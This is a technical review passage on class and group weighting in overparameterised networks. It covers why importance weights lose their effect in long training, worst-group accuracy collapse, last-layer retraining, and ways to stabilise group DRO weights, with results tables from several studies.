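Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They tried class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and tracked the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. Early in training, the weights changed this share considerably. After 1,000 epochs, the share had no clear relationship with the weights.

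The final models also agreed about individual images, with no sign that the weights still affected their predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the 82% uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness.

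The effect of the weights faded long after training accuracy had reached 100%. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, a task that usually takes three or four epochs. With extreme weights, the model's predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights may therefore have a clear effect after three epochs that would disappear in a longer run.

Some training choices preserved part of the effect:

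- **An L2 penalty**, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, kept some influence for the weights.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random units during training, did not. It does not penalise large parameters, so it does not stop the margins from growing.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the signals inside a network, also kept some influence in a residual network, even after 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

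In the two-example case, a penalty that stopped the slope at 5 would leave the boundary at 0.21, and one that stopped it at 2 would leave it at 0.52. The same weight of 8 has a different effect under each penalty. Byrd and Lipton object that an importance weight is supposed to follow from the proportions of the data, but its effect in an interpolating network depends on a penalty that people tune for other reasons.

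Removing data had a different effect from weighting it. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network labelled more test images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This fits the geometric explanation, because removing examples can change which points lie nearest the boundary, while weighting them cannot.

### Losses and targets that keep the weights working

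Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the exponential tail of the usual losses. They replaced it with a loss that, in their main experiments, equals $1/m$ for margins $m \ge 1$ and a rescaled logistic loss below that. Multiplying $1/m$ by 8 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 8, however large the margin. For linearly separable data, they proved that gradient descent converges to a direction that depends on the weights. In the two-example case, the ratio of the margins is the cube root of the weight, so a weight of 8 gives the rare example twice the margin of the common one. The boundary settles at $x = 1/3$ instead of returning to zero.

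The cube root also changes which weight is best. Wang and colleagues studied two classes in a high-dimensional linear problem, with $\tau$ times as many examples in the common class, and found that the weight on rare examples should be about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual importance weight, $\tau$. For a 10:1 imbalance, that is about 1,000 instead of 10. The loss $1/m$ has a slope of size $1/m^2$, so if common examples have a margin of $m$, their total gradient is proportional to $\tau/m^2$. Rare examples have a margin of $w^{1/3}m$, so their total gradient is proportional to $w/(w^{1/3}m)^2 = w^{1/3}/m^2$. The two are equal when $w = \tau^3$. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth on balanced test data if the imbalance is severe enough.

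They then trained networks without regularisation until well after the networks fitted every example, with ten random starts per setting. One task was telling cats from dogs with a 10:1 imbalance, and the other used a 2% sample of CelebA whose four groups had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. The weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both, by up to 9 points of test accuracy. Squaring the CelebA weights improved the polynomial loss further and left cross-entropy largely unchanged. It also raised the ratio between the largest and smallest weights from 44 to about 1,900, so any mislabelled image among the 33 would have a very large influence on training.

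Early stopping still improved results with the polynomial loss, as it did with cross-entropy. On CelebA, the best average result in that comparison came from the polynomial loss with squared weights and early stopping. Cross-entropy on a balanced subset of the data was also a strong baseline.

A different approach is to change the targets that the model has to fit. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) analyses a linear model whose outputs must equal $\pm 1/\Delta_b$ for examples in group $b$, so a smaller $\Delta_b$ means a larger output. This weighting still affects a model that fits every training example exactly, because it changes the outputs that count as an exact fit.

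The majority group consists of examples whose misleading attribute agrees with their label, and the minority group of those where it disagrees. If the genuine and misleading features are equally strong, the error of group $b$ is, up to constants,

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{R^2}{d}\,\alpha_b n_b\right), \qquad \alpha_b = \frac{n_b/\Delta_b^2}{n_+/\Delta_+^2 + n_-/\Delta_-^2},$$

where $R$ measures the strength of the features, $d$ is their number, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the group sizes. Upper and lower bounds have this same form, so the formula captures how the error really scales. A larger value of $\alpha_b n_b$ means a lower error. With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, it takes these values:

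| Targets | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for both groups | 180.5 | 0.5 |
| Inversely proportional to group share | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Adjusting the targets multiplies the minority's value by 19 and divides the majority's by 19. In simulations with these group sizes, worst-group error fell as the minority's targets grew, until the targets reached the inverse of the minority's share. Beyond that point, the majority became the worst group. Adding an L2 penalty lowered worst-group error somewhat in the simulations but changed only the constants in the bounds.

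Both analyses support giving rare examples larger margins. A loss weight of $\tau^3$ under the polynomial loss makes their margin about $\tau$ times as large, and so does setting targets in inverse proportion to group size. But both analyses assume linear models with far more features than examples, so the exact exponents are not reliable settings for a real network.

### Stronger regularisation with group DRO

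The more common solution is to keep cross-entropy and stop the network from fitting every example. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO in three training regimes. Standard training lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. Strong L2 regularisation raised the penalty coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one epoch for the image models and three for BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy in training and test, followed by average test accuracy.

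| Regime and benchmark | ERM, worst group (train → test) | Group DRO, worst group (train → test) | Average test accuracy (ERM, group DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Waterbirds | 100.0% → 60.0% | 100.0% → 76.9% | 97.3%, 97.4% |
| Standard, CelebA | 99.9% → 41.1% | 100.0% → 41.1% | 94.8%, 94.7% |
| Standard, MultiNLI | 99.9% → 65.7% | 99.0% → 66.4% | 82.5%, 82.0% |
| Strong L2, Waterbirds | 35.7% → 21.3% | 97.5% → 84.6% | 95.7%, 96.6% |
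| Strong L2, CelebA | 40.4% → 37.8% | 93.4% → 86.7% | 95.8%, 93.5% |
| Early stopping, Waterbirds | 7.1% → 6.7% | 74.2% → 86.0% | 93.8%, 93.2% |
| Early stopping, CelebA | 14.2% → 25.0% | 85.1% → 88.3% | 94.6%, 91.8% |
| Early stopping, MultiNLI | 78.6% → 66.0% | 83.3% → 77.7% | 82.8%, 81.4% |

With standard training, group DRO and ERM had identical worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and nearly the same on MultiNLI. Regularisation then separated them, partly by making ERM worse. When a model cannot fit every example, ERM sacrifices accuracy on the rare group. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Regularisation therefore helps rare groups only when the training objective protects them, and harms them otherwise.

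The strong penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA dropped by 59 points from training to test under standard training, but by only 7 points with the strong penalty. In the one-epoch runs, test accuracy was sometimes higher than training accuracy, probably because the training figure includes the early steps, when the model was still inaccurate.

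In the standard Waterbirds run, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy against 60.0% for ERM, although both fitted the training data perfectly. This suggests that weights can still affect a network that ends up fitting every example. In theory, their effect disappears in the limit of long training, but 300 epochs may not be close to that limit. Group DRO may also have changed the features that the network learned early on, before the loss became small. We can't tell which explanation is right from one benchmark with 56 training images in its rare group.

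Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalties from 0.01 to 10 for BERT on MultiNLI, and each gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than using no penalty. Stopping after three epochs worked much better, raising worst-group accuracy 11.7 points above ERM. Early stopping is the more sensible first choice for a fine-tuned language model.

ERM is a weak baseline in this table because it was trained with the settings that suited group DRO. Against the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO with early stopping is barely better on Waterbirds and about 9 points better on CelebA, compared with 63 in the table.

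### When worst-group accuracy collapses

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that balancing the classes, which needs no group labels, can raise worst-group accuracy at first, but the gain can disappear with further training. They fine-tuned much longer than usual, on CelebA for about three times the standard number of steps. With either resampling or loss weighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments, and by the end it could be no better than without any balancing.

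CelebA and CivilComments are the two most imbalanced datasets that LaBonte and colleagues balanced. The larger class has 5.7 times as many examples as the smaller one on CelebA and 7.9 times as many on CivilComments, against 3.3 times on Waterbirds. The researchers believe that the network overfits the small group inside the small class, which on CelebA is blond men. When a sampler draws blond and dark-haired people equally often, each blond image appears about 3.4 times per epoch and each dark-haired image about 0.6 times. The network sees many different blond women but the same 1,387 blond men repeatedly.

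Their experiments do not rule out the simpler explanation that the effect of the weights faded, since that would also return a balanced model to the performance of an unbalanced one. The two explanations call for similar precautions. LaBonte and colleagues found that well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. Idrissi and colleagues had reported good results from class-balanced resampling on the same datasets, but they used group labels to choose their settings, and a team that balances only classes may not have those labels.

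Worst-group accuracy can still drop when training uses group labels. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis from the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports the same experiment with balanced groups instead of balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy again dropped sharply on CelebA and CivilComments under both resampling and loss weighting, and also collapsed on MultiNLI under loss weighting. Balancing groups repeats rare examples more often than balancing classes does. If a sampler draws CelebA's four groups equally often, each blond man appears about 29 times per epoch.

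Discarding data avoids the repetition, but its effect depends on where the small groups are. On CelebA the only very small group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Cutting the dark-haired class to the size of the blond one keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. LaBonte and colleagues found that this worked well. On Waterbirds, a small group, landbirds on water, is in the larger class. Cutting that class by a factor of 3.3 leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water and lowers their share from 3.8% to 2.5%. Worst-group accuracy fell.

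The proposed compromise, mixture balancing, first discards part of the larger class until the imbalance reaches a chosen ratio, then draws the two classes equally often from the remaining data. At a 2:1 ratio on Waterbirds, it keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 2,226 landbirds, including about 111 landbirds on water. Each waterbird then appears 1.5 times per epoch on average, compared with 2.2 times under full resampling. Mixture balancing beat resampling, loss weighting and discarding on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, discarding remained better, but mixture balancing made the collapse much milder. Sampling the classes at a 2:1 ratio from the full dataset did worse, because it leaves part of the imbalance uncorrected.

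The ratio needs tuning, and LaBonte and colleagues tested whether this requires group labels. On all three datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy on held-out data led to the same method as selecting by worst-group accuracy. These methods were a 2:1 mixture on Waterbirds (81.1% worst-group accuracy), discarding on CelebA (74.1%) and a 3:1 mixture on the four-group version of CivilComments (77.6%). Selecting by another score that needs no group labels led to full resampling on Waterbirds, which lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points.

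Fitting every training example did not always harm worst-group accuracy in experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it kept improving well past the size at which models fit every training example, while on CivilComments it declined slightly after that point. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse.

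### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to avoid both problems is to apply the weights to examples that the network has not yet fitted. Last-layer retraining first trains the whole network with ordinary ERM, then freezes everything except the final linear layer, resets that layer, and trains it on held-out data. The loss on this data starts well above zero, so the balance of the data can influence the result. Retraining takes little compute because it fits only one linear layer. When the held-out data contains equal numbers of examples from every group, the method is called deep feature reweighting (DFR).

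The method assumes that ERM has already learned the genuine features, such as the shape of a bird, but that the last layer relies too heavily on misleading ones. Researchers were puzzled that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the held-out data was as skewed as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and rejected their own first hypothesis.

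That idea had two parts. During ERM, the features of each class might shrink toward a single point dominated by the majority group, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. Held-out examples would not have shrunk in this way, so gradient descent on them might find a maximum-margin boundary that ignores the misleading feature. Neither part held up:

- They measured the spread of features within each class relative to the distance between classes. It did not approach zero during standard training on any of the four benchmarks, or even after more than three times as many steps.
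- After ten times the standard number of retraining steps, the last layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin solution. Nor did a group's smallest margin on the held-out data predict its test accuracy well, since the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.53.

The slow convergence matches the two-example case, where each halving of the distance takes far more steps than the last. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the maximum-margin theory to explain training runs of ordinary length.

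Hill and colleagues found strong evidence for a simpler explanation, the balance of groups in the held-out data. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM models on the held-out examples. Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of an ERM model trained on data with the held-out set's balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

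On data with the usual proportions and no class balancing, retraining the last layer gave no real gain over ERM on any of the four benchmarks. The gains reported in earlier work came from indirect forms of balancing. Some studies used Waterbirds validation data, which is better balanced than the training data, and others balanced the classes or gave more weight to the first model's mistakes, as Automatic Feature Reweighting does. Hill and colleagues conclude that last-layer methods without group labels probably can't outperform DFR. Published results so far are consistent with this, as Automatic Feature Reweighting scored 1 to 6 points below DFR on all four benchmarks, though the figures come from different teams.

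Last-layer retraining can also repair a collapsed model. On CelebA, weighting the loss during ERM gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining that model's last layer with balanced classes raised its worst-group accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best ERM model, which had trained on a balanced subset. This suggests that much of the collapse occurs in the last layer and that the model's features remain useful. A team with a model trained on badly balanced data therefore need not retrain the whole network.

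### What to log and when to stop

These results support the following procedure for a weighted or group DRO run:

1. **Count repetitions before training.** Divide the number of draws per epoch that go to each group by the number of examples in it. If rare examples appear dozens of times per epoch, plan a shorter run, or discard some of the common examples first.
2. **Log each group separately.** Record training loss, training accuracy and validation accuracy for every group, along with the overall averages. Do this several times per epoch when fine-tuning, because Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopping runs on images lasted only one epoch.
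3. **Run an unweighted model with the same settings.** Compare the two models' validation predictions as training goes on. If they grow more alike while every group's training loss approaches zero, the weights are losing their effect.
4. **Save a checkpoint at every evaluation** and keep the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Without group labels, use the lowest accuracy of any class.
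5. **Stop when worst-group validation accuracy has fallen for several evaluations in a row** while training accuracy on that group is still rising. This pattern suggests that the network is memorising the rare examples.

If the worst group has high training accuracy but low validation accuracy, the model needs more regularisation. For image models, one option is a much larger L2 penalty, with a lower learning rate if training becomes unstable. For fine-tuned language models, the first thing to try is fewer epochs. If the worst group's training accuracy is also low, more regularisation will probably reduce it further, and the group needs more weight or the model needs longer training. If no checkpoint is good enough, another option is to retrain the last layer on held-out data with balanced groups, or balanced classes if group labels are missing.

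Small validation groups make the stopping point uncertain, because their accuracy estimates are noisy and the best-scoring of many checkpoints will look better than it is. Averaging each group's accuracy over a few neighbouring evaluations reduces the chance of stopping at a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

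## Diagnosing and steadying unstable group weights

Worst-group accuracy can collapse even when the group weights are fixed. Group DRO can fail in more ways because its weights change during training. They can jump between groups, swing in slow cycles, drift at random or settle on a group with wrong labels. All four can produce the same symptom, a worst-group accuracy that rises and falls between evaluations. Logging each group's weight, score and number of examples at every step helps to tell them apart.

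A summary number makes long logs easier to read. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, measure how spread out the weights are by the exponential of their entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_g q_g \ln q_g\Big).$$

This is an effective number of groups, which equals $m$ when all $m$ weights are equal and 1 when one group has all the weight. In the earlier four-group example, after ten updates with constant losses, it is still 4.0 with a weight step size of 0.01 but falls to 1.3 with a step size of 0.5. A value that stays near 1 means that one group has nearly all the weight. This concentration also occurs when language models learn to reason on several kinds of problem.

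### Jumping to the group that is currently worst

Yonatan Oren and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), grouped text by topic and trained on the topics with the highest losses. Sagawa and colleagues found this kind of selection unstable in some settings, which is one reason group DRO changes its weights gradually.

The toy problem with groups at $-1$ and $+1$ shows how the instability arises. The best worst-group model is $\theta = 0$. If training always follows the gradient of the worse group, a model just below 0 moves toward $+1$ and overshoots 0. The other group is then worse, so the next step goes back. Each group's gradient still has a magnitude of about 2 near $\theta = 0$, so the steps never shrink. With a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ ends up alternating between about $-0.11$ and $0.11$, and the worst-group loss stays at 1.23 instead of 1. Weighting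 the two groups equally would make the combined gradient zero at $\theta = 0$, so training would stop there.

When group weights are unstable, the training log shows the worst group changing every step or two and the losses of two groups moving in opposite directions. The size of the swings depends on the learning rate. In the toy problem, a rate of 0.01 would reduce them to about $\pm 0.01$. The multiplicative update also oscillates if its step size is so large that the worst group gets nearly all the weight at once.

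### Cycling around a good model

Gradual updates can also fail to settle. Suppose a model uses classifier A on a random fraction $p$ of inputs and classifier B on the rest. A is always wrong on group 1 and always right on group 2, and B is the reverse. The error is then $p$ on group 1 and $1-p$ on group 2, so the worst-group error is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.5.

Let $q$ be the weight on group 1, and let both $p$ and $q$ follow multiplicative updates with a step size of 1. The weight $q$ rises when group 1 has the higher error, and $p$ falls when group 1 has more than half the weight. Starting from $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the run goes as follows:

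| Step | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Weight on group 1 | Worst-group error now | Worst-group error of the average model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 23 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The average model stays close to the best one while the current model gets steadily worse. The weights always lag behind the group errors. At step 23, group 2 has an error of 0.96 but only 56% of the weight.

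A short calculation explains the outward spiral. Let $u = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ and $v = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With a step size of $\eta$ for both players, one round of updates is

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\tanh\tfrac{v}{2}, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\tanh\tfrac{u}{2}.$$

The function $E = \ln\cosh\frac{u}{2} + \ln\cosh\frac{v}{2}$ is zero at the balance point and grows in every direction away from it. Its partial derivatives are $\frac12\tanh\frac{u}{2}$ and $\frac12\tanh\frac{v}{2}$, so the update is always perpendicular to its gradient. Because $E$ is also strictly convex, each update made away from the balance point increases $E$.

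Near the balance point, each step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/4}$. With $\eta = 1$, the distance grows by 12% per step, and one turn around the balance point takes about 14 steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, a turn takes about 126 steps, and the distance doubles about every 555 steps. A smaller step size slows the spiral, but the weights still move outward. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that, in general, multiplicative weights move away from the equilibrium of a zero-sum game if that equilibrium uses every option.

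The convergence guarantee for group DRO covers only the average of the models produced during training, but people deploy a single model, usually the last one or the best checkpoint.

Curvature in the loss can damp the cycle. In the toy problem with squared loss, the weighted loss pulls $\theta$ toward a point between the two groups. Small updates settle at the solution if the weight step size is below one half and spiral outward if it is larger. The classifier-mixing game lacks this damping because its errors are linear in $p$.

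Cycling appears in a log as regular waves in the group weights and losses, with a group's weight typically peaking about a quarter of a cycle after its loss. Worst-group accuracy then depends on when the run stops, and evaluating once per epoch can miss the part of every cycle when it is high.

### Noise from small groups

The log-weights add up the estimated losses from every batch, so they also add up the errors in those estimates. Suppose two groups have the same true loss, single-example losses have a standard deviation of 1, and every batch contains two examples from each group. The difference between the two batch means then has a standard deviation of 1, and after $T$ steps the log of the weight ratio has a standard deviation of $\eta\sqrt{T}$.

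If two groups are equally hard, noise alone would move the log ratio of their weights to 3.2 after 1,000 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, giving one group 24 times the weight of the other. At $\eta = 0.01$, it would have only 1.4 times the weight. The weights drift less in real runs, because extra weight usually lowers a group's loss, which in turn reduces its weight. Dividing losses by small sampling shares increases the noise, as the section on sampling correction explains.

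A true difference between groups accumulates in proportion to $T$, faster than the noise. If one group's loss is really 0.1 higher, the accumulated difference matches the noise after about 100 steps, whatever the step size, but a smaller step size keeps the weights from moving far before then.

When noise drives the group weights, they move irregularly and do not track the groups' validation losses. The largest jumps come at steps when a group has only one or two examples in the batch. A second run with a different random seed is a good test, because noise will move the weights differently, while a group that is really harder will gain weight in both runs.

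### Outliers and wrong labels

A wrong label can produce a high loss throughout training. When an example with a loss of 9.2 is the only one from its group in the batch, a step size of 0.5 multiplies the group's weight by about 100. The weight rises each time the example returns, until the network memorises the wrong label.

In *DORO* (2021), Runtian Zhai and colleagues identified sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause of the poor and unstable results of distributionally robust training. They studied methods that upweight high-loss examples without group labels. To reduce this sensitivity, they leave out the small fraction of examples with the highest losses and apply the robust objective to the rest.

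With labelled groups, this trimming should happen within each group. On Waterbirds, dropping the worst 2% of the whole dataset could remove every waterbird on land, while dropping the worst 5% of that group would remove about three images.

Oren and colleagues found a similar problem with minimising the average loss over the worst fraction of individual sentences. A good language model should give invalid sentences a high loss, so this objective can favour them at the expense of valid ones. They used topics instead because averaging over a whole topic limits the effect of a few invalid sentences, although it can also hide a real failure within the topic.

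Weight that stays on one group can mean either that some labels are bad or that the whole group is hard. Comparing the group's mean and median loss helps to tell which. If three of the 56 waterbirds on land had a loss of 9.2 and the others 0.05, the mean would be 0.54 and the median 0.05. If the whole group were hard, the mean and median would be closer together. The next step is to look at the few examples with the highest losses.

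### Seven remedies and their costs

In this table, $\hat L_g$ is a group's loss in the current batch, $m$ the number of groups and $t$ the step.

| Remedy | Formula | Helps most with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller weight step size | Lower $\eta$ | Jumps and noise | Slower response to a neglected group |
| Moving average of losses | $S_g \leftarrow (1-\rho)S_g + \rho \hat L_g$ | Jumps from single batches | A delay of about $1/\rho$ observations |
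| Clipping | $\min(\hat L_g, c)$ | Outliers | Groups with losses above $c$ look equally bad |
| Mixing in uniform weights | $(1-\epsilon)\,q_g + \epsilon/m$ | Weights stuck on one group | Easy groups always keep some weight |
| KL penalty | $q_g \propto q_g^{1/(1+\eta\lambda)} \exp\big(\frac{\eta L_g}{1+\eta\lambda}\big)$ | Concentration, cycling and old noise | A softer target than the worst-group loss |
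| Cap on multipliers | $1 + (U-1)\,e_g^{\gamma}$ | Very uneven model updates | The worst group may need more than the cap |
| Optimistic update | $q_g \propto q_g \exp\big(\eta(2L_g^{(t)} - L_g^{(t-1)})\big)$ | Cycling | More noise at each step |

A moving average of the group losses spreads a jump over several steps but adds almost the same total to the log-weight, so random drift continues. Averaging works better with a KL penalty, which makes the influence of old losses fade.

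Mixing in uniform weights keeps a group's weight from shrinking toward zero during a long run. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and four groups, no weight falls below 0.025 or exceeds 0.925. In the four-group example, suppose groups 1 and 3 swap losses after 100 steps at a step size of 0.5. Their weights take another 100 steps to become equal without mixing, but at most seven with mixing after every update.

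The KL penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the relative entropy between $q$ and equal weights from the weighted loss. Each update multiplies the old log-weights by $1/(1+\eta\lambda)$, and with constant losses the weights settle at the softmax $q_g \propto \exp(L_g/\lambda)$. With $m$ groups, minimising the penalised objective can leave the worst-group loss up to $\lambda \ln m$ above its minimum. A fixed $\lambda$ also weakens the reweighting as losses fall. With $\lambda = 1$, group losses of 0.15 and 0.05 give weights that differ by only about 10%.

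The penalty can also stop cycling. In the classifier-mixing game, a penalty strength of more than a quarter of the model's step size turns the outward spiral into an inward one. The penalty generally moves the solution, but it doesn't in this game because the solution happens to have equal weights.

The optimistic update responds to the trend in the losses. Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved that the last step of optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, if the step size is small enough. In the classifier-mixing game, with the same start and a step size of 1 for both players, the worst-group error stays within 0.01 of the best value from step 14 on. The plain update had an error of 0.85 at step 15. If the noise in successive losses is independent, $2L^{(t)} - L^{(t-1)}$ has five times the variance of a single loss, so the optimistic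 update suits large, balanced batches.

Decreasing the model's learning rate over time can also help. Soma and colleagues note that learning rates proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ make their algorithm more stable in practice and often work better than fixed ones.

### How strong the penalty should be

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech recognition, shows how far the weights can concentrate without a penalty. The researchers trained a network to predict hidden parts of audio recordings. Four random codebooks, which turn sound into discrete targets, gave four versions of the task, and each version was treated as a group. All groups used the same audio, so the experiment provides evidence about how weights behave but not about rare data.

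At one step of training without the penalty, the four losses were 3.31, 3.31, 3.29 and 3.35, and the last group had all the weight, though its loss was only about 1% above the next highest. With the penalty, the losses were between 3.41 and 3.58 and the weights were between 0.23 and 0.28. Those weights are almost exactly proportional to $\exp(L_g/\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1$.

After fine-tuning on labelled speech in five languages, the average word error rates were:

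| Weighting of the four codebooks | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.9% |
| Group DRO, no penalty | 9.1% |
| Group DRO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 8.6% |
| Group DRO, $\lambda = 1.0$ | 8.4% |
| Group DRO, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 8.6% |

Unpenalised group DRO did slightly worse than equal weights, and all three penalties did better. The differences are small, but the results do not depend on finding exactly the right strength.

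Other penalties are more sensitive to their strength $\kappa$. A common one is the squared distance from equal weights, $\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_g (q_g - \frac1m)^2$. For the four losses 0.1, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.2, $\kappa = 2$ gives weights of 0.04, 0.29, 0.59 and 0.09, while $\kappa = 0.5$ puts all the weight on the third group. The usual way to choose $\kappa$ is to train one model for each candidate value.

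Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, learn $\kappa$ during training instead. They split the problem into two levels:

- **The lower level** trains the last layer on the training data, with group weights that respond to the training losses under the penalty.
- **The upper level** adjusts $\kappa$ and the rest of the network to reduce the worst-group loss on validation data.

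The lower problem is convex in the last layer, which makes it manageable. Shen and colleagues solve the two levels together by adding a penalty for failing to solve the lower one. They prove that the result should generalise about as well as an exhaustive grid search, without the error from restricting $\kappa$ to a few values. They also extend the method to changes within groups and to training data that mostly lacks group labels. They report large gains in worst-group accuracy when the groups' proportions and contents shift together.

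The method does not learn the weight step size. It also uses the validation data to train most of the network, so a fair evaluation of the final model requires another set of labelled examples.

### Extrapolating the weights

Optimistic updates extrapolate the losses. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, extrapolate the group weights and use the result in the model's update. With equal step sizes, it is

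$$\bar q = q^{(t)} + \big(q^{(t)} - q^{(t-1)}\big).$$

With extrapolation, a group whose weight rose from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as 0.5 in the next model update. Extrapolated weights can also be negative. A group whose weight fell from 0.06 to 0.02 would count as $-0.02$, and the update would push slightly toward a higher loss on that group. Handling these negative values is one of the harder parts of the proof.

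Some earlier methods extrapolated the model's parameters instead, which requires extra copies of a large network. Storing a second set of group weights takes almost no memory and works with standard optimisers such as Adam.

Cao and colleagues' theory covers a single neuron, which applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Its squared loss is not convex, and the labels may contain arbitrary errors. Unlike the standard result for group DRO, the guarantee applies to the final model. Under the mixture of groups that is worst for the best neuron, the final model's loss is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. Even with one group, no efficient algorithm can bring that constant down to 1. The constant in their bound is more than 19,000 even with all the problem-specific constants set to 1. They did not try to make it small, so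 the result shows that the approach is sound in principle but gives little indication of how accurate the model will be.

A preliminary test applied the update to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. It started from an existing pretraining method that adjusts how much text comes from each source, and replaced that method's exponential update with one that adds extrapolation and a KL penalty. After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy over 11 tasks was 49.9%, against 48.9% for the original method. About two-thirds of the gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 63.6%. The average gain on the other ten tasks was 0.3 points. The test does not separate the effect of extrapolation from that of the penalty.

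### STaR-DRO, a combination of remedies

STaR-DRO combines several of these remedies for a task in which most batches lack most groups. Fodeh and colleagues fine-tuned language models to analyse messages between patients and clinicians. For each sentence, a model must choose among nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, add a more specific sub-code and quote the supporting words. The nine codes are the groups, and the two most common make up more than 65% of the labels. The training set has only 1,268 sentences, and each processor handled three examples per batch.

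One step of the method works as follows:

1. Update a moving average $S_g$ of the loss of every group in the batch. The coefficient $\rho$ falls from 0.3 to 0.03 during training.
2. Divide each $S_g$ by the average over the groups in the batch, weighted by their number of examples. The result $a_g$ is above 1 for groups that are harder than average. It is zero for absent groups.
3. Update the weights by
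$$q_g \leftarrow \big[\,q_g^{\alpha-1} + (\alpha-1)\,\eta\, a_g - \tau\,\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$
where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one.
4. Convert each weight into a multiplier for the loss on that group's part of the output.

The third step replaces the entropy in the usual derivation with Tsallis entropy. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the resulting update becomes the multiplicative update, and at $\alpha = 2$ it becomes ordinary gradient ascent followed by a move to the nearest valid weights. Between these values, it can set the weights of easy groups to exactly zero. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and a step size of 0.5, the two easiest groups in the four-group example lose all their weight after two steps. The main experiments used values of $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 1.3 and much smaller steps.

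With $m$ groups, the multiplier for a group in the batch is

$$1 + (U-1)\left(\frac{m q_g - 1}{m - 1}\right)^{\gamma}$$

if $q_g$ is above $1/m$, and 1 otherwise. With nine groups and the usual $U = 15$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, a group with a weight of 0.246 gets a multiplier of 4.4, and no group can get more than 15.

Every multiplier is at least 1, but easy groups still lose influence because the method divides the total loss by the sum of the multipliers. If half of the output has a multiplier of 4.4 and the other half has 1, the second half's share of the loss weight falls from 50% to 19%. The cap prevents that share from shrinking toward zero, which can happen in group DRO.

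The table compares F1 scores for the codes. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted codes that are right) and recall (the share of true codes that the model finds).

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

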